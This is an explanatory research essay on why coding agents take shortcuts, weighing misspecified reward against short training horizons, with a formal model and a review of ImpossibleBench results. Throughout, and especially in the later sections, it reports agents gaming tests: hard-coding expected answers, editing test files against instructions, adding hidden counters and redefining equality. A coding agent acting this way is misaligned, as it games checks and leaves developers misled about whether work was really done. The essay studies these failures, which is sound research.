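# Short horizon or misspecified reward: explaining the shortcuts that coding agents take

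## The two explanations and the shortcuts they are meant to explain

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a programming task. Developers train these agents largely by having them attempt tasks and scoring the results, usually with automated tests. Agents sometimes pass the tests by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that returns the expected answers without computing them, or code that works but is needlessly hard to change later. One explanation is that the reward is misspecified, so an agent can pass the tests without doing the job. Another is that the agent is trained on a short horizon, so the bad code causes problems only after the period that the score covers. The two explanations call for different fixes, but a single piece of bad code can look like evidence for either.

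### How an agent works and how training scores it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message. The main product is often the changed files on the user's machine, and the message just accompanies them.

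In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score as its reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. A coding agent receives one score per episode, which covers all its work from receiving the task to submitting a solution. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team trains its own agent. The team picks a problem, runs a group of attempts at it, and updates the model according to the quality of the solutions.

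In *SWE-Master* (2026), a patch (a set of edits to the code) earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed and must keep passing, which guards against regressions (changes that break something that worked before). If an attempt runs out of time or steps, the training program submits whatever code exists and halves any reward. A single number at the end of a long run gives little information about which of the many actions helped. It also gives the agent no reason to abstain from submitting a patch. According to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pass/fail reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely.

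Good software has to be correct, secure, efficient and readable, and these goals are hard to combine into one number. Developers base rewards on tests because correctness is the one goal that a machine can check by running the program. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards from running code remained dominant. Tests are also easy to produce in bulk. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, explain how their pipeline takes a change that programmers have already merged on GitHub, splits it into the fix and its tests, and restores the repository to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and after that no person has to judge anything. Some developers score more than correctness. Cursor's rewards, for example, also cover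 coding style and succinctness.

A coding agent can read or run visible tests while it works, but it never sees held-out tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests exercise each feature of a program separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

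### Two shortcuts

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the working days from one date to another, both included, and the visible tests contain two pairs of dates. An agent submits this:

```python
def working_days(start, end):
    if (start, end) == ("2026-03-02", "2026-03-06"):
        return 5
    if (start, end) == ("2026-03-02", "2026-03-09"):
        return 6
    return 0
```

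Both tests pass, and the function is useless for almost any other pair of dates. Programmers call this hard-coding or special-casing. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, checks for it by searching the patch for values that also occur in the tests, then changing a suspicious input slightly and examining the output. Moving the first end date back by one day would expose this function. Larger programs can be hard-coded too. One agent in *SpecBench* produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs.

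Now take a shop whose software adds tax to an order in four places: invoices, quotes, receipts and a monthly export. The task is to add refunds. An agent submits this:

```python
def refund_total(order):
    net = sum(line.price * line.quantity for line in order.lines)
    tax = net * (0.07 if order.region == "north" else 0.19)
    return round(net + tax, 2)
```

Every refund comes out right, but the same three lines already appear in the four other functions, so this is the fifth copy. When a tax rate changes, somebody has to find and edit all five, and any copy they miss will produce wrong totals. A better patch would move the calculation into one function that the other five call. The duplication reduces maintainability, the ease with which people can change code later without breaking it. The extra work that today's code creates for later tasks is a deferred cost.

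Agents do write code like this. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to extend a small addition function to more number types over three steps. In 17 of 23 configurations, the model pasted in a separate definition for every type, although a single generic definition would have covered them all. Both versions pass the same tests. Across the benchmark, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed a separate check on structure.

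### The reward explanation

A developer has to train a model on a score that a computer can calculate, and any such score leaves gaps between what it rewards and what the developer intended. Training makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, regardless of why it scored well, and a stronger model finds more of the gaps. On this view, shortcuts are an expected result of long optimisation against an imperfect check, and fixing one gap leaves the rest. The Qwen Team hold that tests, grading rubrics and learned judges are all "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", and that training widens the distance between the two.

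The working-days function fits this account closely. It gets a score of 1, just as a real calculation would, even though it is already a bad answer when it is submitted, regardless of what happens later.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early definition of "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises an objective but violates the intent behind it. Their example is a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

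### The horizon explanation

Suppose instead that the tests are excellent. The score still closes at submission. The next training task begins from a freshly restored repository, so the agent never has to work on code it wrote in an earlier episode, and whatever trouble that code would have caused never reaches the reward. Care for later programmers then earns nothing. It may even cost something: Cursor's training subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls and the amount of text, and merging four old copies into one function takes more of both than pasting a fifth. (Cursor's rewards for style and sound engineering may pull the other way.)

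According to *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026), a benchmark's tests may accept a brittle, hard-coded fix just as readily as well-organised code that is easy to build on. The two come apart only later, when new requirements force somebody to change the code.

This explanation fits the refund function. The patch is correct and would pass even a complete check of the program's current behavior. Programmers have long called the burden that such a patch leaves behind "technical debt". The term comes from Cunningham (1992). *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* compared shipping first-time code to borrowing money, and the time later spent on not-quite-right code to interest.

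### Two questions to tell them apart

Either explanation can be stretched to cover both shortcuts, but then the two no longer conflict. The shop's owner surely wanted software that is easy to change, so one can argue that the tests mis-scored the fifth copy too, which makes it a case of misspecified reward. Amodei and colleagues listed harmful side effects alongside reward hacking as two ways of writing down the wrong objective. One can also argue that a longer horizon would have deterred the working-days function, because it would have failed within a week, when a customer entered other dates.

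Narrower meanings restore the disagreement. A misspecified reward is a score that ranks some bad result for the present task at or above a good one. A short horizon is an objective that counts nothing, or little, of what happens after the episode ends. Two questions follow, both of which also have an exact form in terms of how a score ranks possible results:

- The perfect-check question: would the failure persist if the check judged present behaviour without error and the horizon stayed short?
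- The longer-horizon question: would the failure persist if later work also counted, but the same kind of check judged it?

A lookup table for the working-days function would no longer score under a perfect check, but it would still score over a longer horizon with the same two date tests, because it would keep passing them. The refund function would pass a perfect check of its present behaviour. It would cause the agent trouble when a later task changed the tax rate and the agent had to edit it in five places, provided that the later tests covered all five.

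Structural checks complicate this a little. In another task from Zhu and colleagues, a program already had a routine for reading and validating search filters, and the agent had to accept filters in a new format. The researchers' check looked for signs of a second, parallel validator, such as new code for parsing whole numbers, and could flag the duplication without a later task. But such a rule is a forecast of later problems, based on signs a computer can detect today, rather than a judgement of present behaviour. It covers only the problems that its author foresaw.

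### Why the diagnosis matters

If the shortcuts come from a misspecified reward, the remedy is a better check, such as held-out tests, more varied inputs, or a review of how the agent reached its result. If they come from a short horizon, the score has to include later consequences, either by running later tasks or by estimating how much work they would take.

The wrong remedy can leave the failure in place or make it worse. For example, the fifth copy would pass a thousand held-out tests of refund totals. If a developer instead extends the score over ten later tasks but keeps the two date tests, the lookup table earns its reward ten more times, and an agent that replaced it with a real calculation would risk failing a test for no gain.

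Rewarding an agent for its effect on the future can also create new bad incentives. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave agents in simple simulated worlds an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They reasoned that side effects matter because other tasks will follow in the same environment. But if a person is eating, any future task that involves the food will soon be impossible, so under the plain version of this reward the agent gains by taking the food away. The researchers removed this incentive by not counting future tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Their proof that this works covers only environments without chance events.

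The same distinction appears in current work on coding agents. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate code that is harder to build on from code that already fails earlier tests. They point out that the two need different remedies, and trace most of the later difficulty in their experiment to the failing tests.

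### Rival explanations

Both explanations assume that the agent could have done better and that the score gave it no reason to, but some shortcuts may instead come from a lack of skill. An agent may hard-code an answer because it cannot work out the real calculation, or paste a fifth copy of the same code because it never found the other four. Lack of skill is a serious possibility because about half of all results in the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues failed the functional tests, even though training usually rewards correct behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that newer models from the same company always scored higher at maintaining code over many rounds of change. Growing skill would produce that pattern, but so would a change in how the companies train their models.

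Vague instructions are another possible explanation. Cursor's engineers collected tasks from their own coding sessions, and the median description was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks they examined. The Qwen Team found candidate training tasks that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required a typing error in the output. An agent that reproduces such an error looks like it is cheating, but it may have had no other way to pass. Clearer instructions help only partly, however. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) explicitly told agents to write good code. This reduced redundant code in the first versions by up to a third, but as the agents extended their work, quality declined at the same rate as without the instruction.

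Learned habit is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. A model may repeat a pattern from its training regardless of what the current score rewards. Chen and colleagues recalculated their rankings with more weight on early or on late rounds of work. Models from MiniMax, OpenAI's GPT series and DeepSeek ranked lower as later rounds counted for more, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models ranked higher, and models from the same company tended to move together. The researchers conjecture that training strategies explain this pattern. A habit may have developed from a misspecified reward or a short horizon in earlier training, and it can outlast the conditions that produced it. An experiment that changes only the test given to a finished model may therefore find no change in behaviour even where the score was the original cause. To exclude habit, researchers have to change the score during training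 and see whether the behaviour changes. Skill and instructions are easier to examine, because a researcher can explicitly ask the same model for the general calculation or the shared function and see whether it can write one.

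## A formal test for telling the two causes apart

Whether a shortcut comes from a faulty check or a short horizon depends on how the score ranks the different pieces of code an agent could have submitted. A little arithmetic makes the perfect-check and longer-horizon questions exact and shows where the two causes overlap.

### True value and reward

Let x be the code that an agent submits at the end of an episode. Stage 0 is the task itself, and stages 1 to n are the changes that people or agents later make to the same program. At each stage the code has a true value, written v₀(x), v₁(x) and so on. This is how well the program does its job at that stage, minus the effort of getting it there. The true value of the submission is the sum over all stages:

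V(x) = v₀(x) + L(x), where L(x) = v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x)

Nobody knows the later value L(x) at submission, so it stands for an average over the changes that might plausibly come.

The reward is the score that the check gives within the episode, R(x) = c₀(x). The check may misjudge the present task, by an amount e(x) = c₀(x) − v₀(x), and the score leaves out L(x) altogether. So:

R(x) − V(x) = e(x) − L(x)

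The reward minus the true value equals e(x) − L(x), where e(x) is the check's error now and L(x) is the later value that the reward omits. A misspecified reward causes harm through e(x), and a short horizon causes harm through L(x).

A gap that is the same for every possible submission does no harm, because training favours whichever submission scores higher, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. The gap does harm when it differs enough between a bad submission and a good one to reverse their order or produce a tie. Ties are common with pass/fail tests. *The Verification Horizon* points out that such rewards cannot distinguish between levels of quality in a fix. When patches tie, any small additional pressure, such as a penalty on effort, decides which one training favours.

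### A worked example

Suppose an agent has one task, and three changes to the same program will follow. Each stage is worth 1 if the program is fully correct, minus the effort spent. The agent can take one of three approaches and keeps to it throughout:

- The hard-coded program passes the visible tests at an effort of 0.05 per stage, but it is only 0.2 correct.
- The quick patch is correct, but every change makes the next one harder. Its efforts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.
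- The clean design is correct and takes more work at first. Its efforts are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Assume that the developer measures effort accurately, so that any check error concerns correctness. The visible tests give the hard-coded program full marks when it deserves 0.2, which is an error of 0.8 at each stage. They judge the other two approaches correctly. There are four ways to score the agent:

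| Scoring rule | Hard-coded | Quick patch | Clean design | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests, short horizon | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Hard-coded |
| Perfect check, short horizon | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Quick patch |
| Visible tests, long horizon | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | Hard-coded |
| Perfect check, long horizon | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | Clean design |

Scoring by visible tests over a short horizon corresponds to ordinary training, and it selects the hard-coded program, the worst of the three. Scoring by a perfect check over the long horizon gives the true value V. If the developer repairs only the check, the quick patch scores highest. If the developer extends only the horizon, the hard-coded program still scores highest, and its lead over the clean design grows from 0.35 to 0.5. The clean design scores highest only when the developer does both.

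The sizes of e(x) and L(x) are a poor guide to the cause. The hard-coded program is truly worth 2.7 less than the clean design, but ordinary training scores it 0.35 higher, a swing of 3.05. Check error contributes 0.8 of that swing and omitted later value contributes 2.25, so the short horizon looks like the main cause. But scoring the later stages with the same tests does not fix the ranking, because the 0.8 error recurs at each of the four stages. The errors add up to 3.2, which raises the program's score from its true value of 0.6 to 3.8.

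### The two questions and the four verdicts

A submission x is a failure of the score if there is a better alternative y that the score does not prefer. In symbols, V(x) < V(y) but R(x) ≥ R(y). The two questions ask whether x would still do at least as well as y under a different score:

- The perfect-check question: is v₀(x) ≥ v₀(y)?
- The longer-horizon question: is c₀(x) + … + cₙ(x) ≥ c₀(y) + … + cₙ(y)?

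Each question has two answers, which gives four possible verdicts:

| Does the failure persist under a perfect check? | Does it persist over a longer horizon? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misspecified reward |
| Yes | No | Short horizon |
| No | No | Either repair is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Neither repair is enough alone |

Each verdict applies to one pair of results, so the same training setup can produce different verdicts for different failures. The hard-coded program scores lower than the clean design under a perfect check (0.15 against 0.6) but higher over a longer horizon (3.8 against 3.3), so this failure comes from a misspecified reward. The quick patch scores higher than the clean design under a perfect check (0.8 against 0.6) but lower over a longer horizon (2.6 against 3.3), so it comes from a short horizon.

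A failure can survive either repair on its own. Suppose the later tests for the shop that calculates tax in five places cover only invoices. The agent updates the invoice copy each time and ignores the other four, so each change takes an effort of only 0.1 and leaves the program half correct. The quick patch still beats the clean design under a perfect check of the first stage, by 0.8 to 0.6. Over four stages, the patch scores 0.8 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.5 on the visible tests, which also beats the clean design's 3.3, but the patch's true value is only 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0. To correct the ranking, the developer has to both count the later tasks and test them properly.

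These verdicts describe what a score favours, which may differ from what an agent does. By definition, x cannot beat y when the score is the true value. If an agent trained on the true value still submitted x, the cause would have to be something else, such as a lack of skill or a habit from earlier training.

### When later tasks expose hard-coding

The hard-coded program did well over the long horizon because every later stage took as little effort as the first. In practice, later changes bring new requirements, which usually bring new tests. A lookup table has no entries for inputs written after the agent built it, so the agent has to extend the table or fail the new tests.

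As long as the hard-coded program keeps passing, its score over four stages is 4 minus its total effort. The clean design scores 3.3, so hard-coding scores lower once its total effort exceeds 0.7. The first stage took 0.05, so for that to happen the three later stages would have to average more than about 0.22 each. If the program fails the tests at even one later stage and gets no credit for correctness there, its score drops to 2.8.

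The verdict on hard-coding then changes from "misspecified reward" to "either repair is enough". But the longer horizon works here by improving the check. The new requirements act as held-out tests and reveal that the program was wrong from the start, so the longer horizon can fix hard-coding even when none of the harm is delayed.

An experiment that adds later tasks can therefore change both how many stages count and how much evidence there is about present behaviour, so researchers need controls to separate the two. They can take the inputs from the later tests that the original task already covered and use them as held-out tests at the first stage. If hard-coding disappears, better evidence about present behaviour was enough. They can also run the later stages with only the original tests. If hard-coding remains, counting more stages did not help by itself. If the agent can read each new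 test before it submits, it may just add more entries to its table of hard-coded answers, and whether the later tasks stop hard-coding then depends on how much effort that takes.

### Why the two causes overlap

Any short horizon can be rewritten as a long horizon with a faulty reward. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) treats a finite horizon as a set of weights on future rewards, equal to 1 up to some step and 0 after it. An agent that stops caring at submission therefore behaves exactly like one that cares forever but receives zero reward for everything afterwards. Zero is the wrong reward for code that breaks next month, so on this description the reward is misspecified. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes more generally that explicit discounting is unnecessary, because the environment's rewards can express any preference for early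 or late benefits.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where both versions appear. An AI assistant is talking to a user whose accumulated satisfaction is 10 and who will leave if it falls to zero. A moderately detailed answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, so its average is 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so its average is 4.5. But with one answer left to give, the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has. This raises the averages to 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer. The paper describes this both as the process ending before the full loss arrives and as the reward function cutting the loss off at 10, and the mathematics is the same.

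The conversion also works in the other direction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write down the objective of an agent that maximises only its next reward. They note that this is the same as setting the discount factor to 0 or the horizon to one step. Such an agent can still behave as if it were far-sighted, provided that the next reward already includes the correct value of the future. (Their own method adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later.)

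The mathematics behind this comes from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner and can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start. Klassen's simplified version charges 1 point per step and adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, and the agent can repeat them indefinitely.

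Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this amount to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step forward adds 3 to the reward, a step back subtracts 3, and going round in a circle adds nothing overall.

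Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under potential-based shaping, the value of taking an action in state s and acting optimally afterwards falls by Φ(s). This reduction is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. They also proved a partial converse. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, no other additive change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the rules of the environment are unrestricted. A plain bonus for code that looks tidy, for example, may change which policies are optimal.

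Now let the potential of each state be the highest total reward that the agent can still obtain from it. The best action in every state then earns exactly zero on average, and every other action earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the same actions as a perfect planner. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "reward horizon" for the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. Shaping can shorten the reward horizon to as little as one step without making the underlying goal any less long-term.

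The worked example shows the effect. Start with the scores from the perfect check over a short horizon, and subtract the losses that each approach will cause later, where a loss is any shortfall from the full 1 point per stage:

- Hard-coded: 0.15 − 2.55 = −2.4
- Quick patch: 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4
- Clean design: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

The clean design now wins within a single episode. Each figure is the true value minus 3, so the ranking is the same as the true ranking. The prediction does not have to be very accurate. The quick patch leads by 0.2 at the first stage but later loses 0.9 more than the clean design, so a forecast that captured just a quarter of that later difference would put the clean design ahead.

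Ending the episode at submission leaves the potential of the final state in the total reward. In a run that continues to its natural end, the shaping terms cancel out, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, warn that a finite horizon biases potential-based shaping. For a coding agent, though, the leftover potential is useful because it makes the score at submission reflect the future upkeep of the code.

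Predicting later maintenance effort cannot make up for weak tests, however. Suppose a developer keeps the visible tests and subtracts only the predicted later effort from the score. The hard-coded program scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8, the clean design scores 0.3 and the quick patch scores −0.4. The hard-coded program again scores highest, because it takes little effort to maintain as long as nobody notices that it is wrong. Masud and colleagues recommend rewarding secondary qualities only when the code has passed its tests. This is sound advice if the tests measure correctness well, but in this example the hard-coded program passes them too.

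A "perfect check" could mean one that judges present behaviour without error, or one that judges total value, including the future, without error. The second kind would eliminate every shortcut in the example, so every short-horizon failure would count as a misspecified reward. The perfect-check question therefore covers only present behaviour.

We also have to decide what "horizon" means. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, imagines a supervisor who perfectly predicts the consequences of a model's actions and gives feedback immediately. The training updates would be identical to those from waiting for the consequences to happen, but Carlsmith still defines the horizon by consequences that have actually occurred and influenced training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly describes short-sighted training as making no updates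 based on outcomes beyond a limited time. By this convention, a reward that includes predicted upkeep still has a short horizon, even though the agent may have to think far ahead to earn it.

### When the cost falls and when the evidence appears

Developers often score short-term results because long-term results are slow and difficult to measure, and both causes are then present. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise training chatbots on immediate user satisfaction. This practice assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable proxy for what will benefit them over time, which combines a short horizon with a proxy error. *Position* (2026), also about chatbots, gives a reason for the combination. Well-being is delayed and hard to observe, so developers train on immediately available signals instead, such as engagement.

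With code, we can often tell the two causes apart by asking when a shortcut causes problems and when evidence of those problems becomes available. There are three cases.

**The harm is immediate.** The hard-coded working-days function, for example, is already wrong at submission, and evidence of the error is available then, even if the existing tests miss it.

**Some shortcuts cause problems later but are visible at submission.** One example is the fifth copy of the tax calculation, which an immediate check can penalise if it also looks at structure.

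Sometimes a design's drawbacks, and the evidence of them, appear only after submission. Suppose the shop unexpectedly expands into a country where the tax rate depends on the product instead of the region. A design that calculates tax once per order now needs a lot of rework, while one that happens to calculate it line by line needs very little. If nobody could have foreseen the expansion, a reviewer could not have told from the code or the task at submission which design was better. Only a score that waits for the later task can record the extra rework.

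In a single project, a later problem that nobody could have foreseen is bad luck, and it would be unfair to call the original code a failure. Over thousands of projects, though, certain designs might cope better with surprises. Training that includes later tasks could learn this pattern even if nobody can explain it. If researchers then identify the pattern, they can check for it as soon as code is written, and some problems that were unforeseeable become predictable. The boundary between foreseeable and unforeseeable problems therefore depends on how well people can currently recognize the warning signs.

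Current checks may not be good at detecting maintainability problems in submitted code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that agents solve fewer tasks when they build on agent-written code than when they build on human code. Many traditional measures of maintainability do not explain the difference. The clearest signals were subtler changes, such as in how the code validates inputs and handles errors, along with the size of the later code and the difficulty of the task. Some of this evidence was already in the code at submission, but a check built from the traditional measures would have missed much of it.

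### Three meanings of a longer horizon

People use "longer horizon" for at least three different changes to training: giving the agent a longer task, raising the discount factor, and counting later tasks in the score. Of these, only the third always adds the missing value L(x).

A longer task, with more steps before submission, can help when the agent has to build on its own earlier work within the same episode, because messy code then causes some of its problems before the agent is scored. Problems that appear after submission still don't affect the score. Longer tasks also create new opportunities for reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the undeserved reward and neither is sufficient alone. They argue that this can be much harder to detect than a single bad action.

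With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away has a weight of γᵏ. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contain about half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95 this is about 13.5 steps, and Hutter estimates that such an agent plans no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a stricter version, which counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. For γ = 0.95, covering all but 1% takes 90 steps.

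A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward 200 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value, so raising the discount factor would give the final result much more weight in the agent's decisions. But if training gives no reward after submission, raising it would not make the agent take into account effects on the next programmer, because the later rewards are zero at any discount factor.

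Once the score includes later tasks, the discount factor matters again. In the worked example, the clean design beats the quick patch only if each stage counts for at least about 0.47 times as much as the one before. If a stage takes 200 steps, this requires a discount factor of at least about 0.996 per step. A developer who counted later tasks but kept the factor at 0.95 would still get the quick patch.

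The number of later tasks also matters. With no discounting, the quick patch leads by 0.8 to 0.6 after the first stage. After one later task the two approaches are tied at 1.5, and after a second the clean design leads by 2.4 to 2.1. An experiment with only one later task would therefore show no difference between them.

Hutter observes that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one, so no fixed number of later tasks is enough for every project. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves a similar point about planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead. It constructs an environment in which every reward lies one step beyond the planner's horizon. At each fork, a misleading estimate makes the worthless path look better, so the planner earns no reward.

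It also matters whether the horizon moves. A developer could score an agent on a fixed set of tasks, or always on the current task and the next one. Lattimore and Hutter show how a moving horizon can go wrong, using an agent that looks two steps ahead and can either collect a reward now or wait one step for a slightly larger one. It waits, but at the next step it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never collects anything. A coding agent with a moving horizon could likewise keep postponing a clean-up to the next task. A fixed endpoint avoids the problem, but the developer has to decide in advance how long the project will last.

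Finally, the episode that developers define may differ from the period that training teaches the agent to care about. Carlsmith discusses experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day was a separate episode. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods, which directly reinforce the actions that earned reward, learned to take the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. Agents that gave more often also started more days with a gift, which raised their estimate of the value of giving. Coding tasks aren't linked in this way when each one starts from a freshly restored repository. If a developer let an agent's files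 carry over between tasks, the real horizon could be longer than the episode, and the developer would need an experiment to find out.

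## Hard-coding answers when the tests contradict the task

An agent can pass an ordinary coding benchmark by solving the problem or by hard-coding the answers, and the pass alone does not show which it did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. No correct program can pass them, so an agent that passes must have broken its instructions. Because the check is wrong by design, the benchmark is a good first case for the perfect-check and longer-horizon questions.

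### Tests that no correct program can pass

The researchers started from two existing benchmarks. In LiveCodeBench, the agent writes a single function to solve a programming-contest problem. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to find and edit the right files in a large repository. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, altered the tests in one of two ways. In the one-off variant, it changed a single expected value. In the conflicting variant, it kept the original test and added a copy that demands a different answer for the same input.

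For the working-days function, the correct count from Monday 2 March to Friday 6 March 2026 is 5. A one-off change would change the test's expected value to 6. A conflicting change would keep the test for 5 and add another for 6, so an ordinary function must fail one of the two.

Each variant has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either one passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

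The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a report on the failed tests after each attempt. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test, and an agent that obeyed would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The two sets differ in program size and in the tools the agents had, so the gap has no single explanation.

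Lack of skill is a poor explanation for these results. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were easy in the original benchmark. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which takes longer to gain on a hard task.

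### Four ways to pass

The passing runs show four kinds of cheating:

- **Editing the tests.** The agent changes the test file, despite the instruction not to.
- **Special-casing.** The program hard-codes the expected answers, like the working-days function.
- **Keeping extra records.** The program behaves differently on successive calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database routine so that it returned a different database name the second time the test called it.
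- **Redefining comparison.** The agent changes what "equal" means. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any text, which satisfied two tests that demanded different codes.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating more widely across the four kinds, each of which made up more than 14% of their cheating runs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers for specific test inputs.

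Editing the tests is the hardest kind of cheating to judge. In one task, an altered test required a copied object to hold a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require the same class and explained why in a comment. This broke an explicit instruction, but it also made the test agree with the task. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the recorded cheats are such corrections, which a developer might welcome. The cheating rates for Claude models are therefore a better measure of disobedience than of bad code.

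### What raises and lowers the rate

Zhong and colleagues changed several features of the set-up, with large effects on some models:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Repeated submissions | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
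| Option to flag the task | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions were to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is contradictory when the tests are wrong. This wording explains only part of the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated in more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when the next version dropped the demand to pass the tests. The strictest version, which told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% but o3's only to 33%.

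Repeated submissions also raised honest performance, from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks. The option to flag a task let the agent end the run by asking for human help. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also somewhat lowered honest performance on the original benchmark. An agent cannot special-case a value it has never seen, so this result doesn't show whether the agent would have cheated given the chance. Making the tests read-only preserved more of the honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still special-case tests or redefine how values are compared.

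### Cheating on tasks that can be solved

Unlike impossible tasks, which an agent has no honest way to pass, most tasks in *EvilGenie* have a correct solution. It gives agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a file for the solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agent can edit all of these. The researchers hold out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

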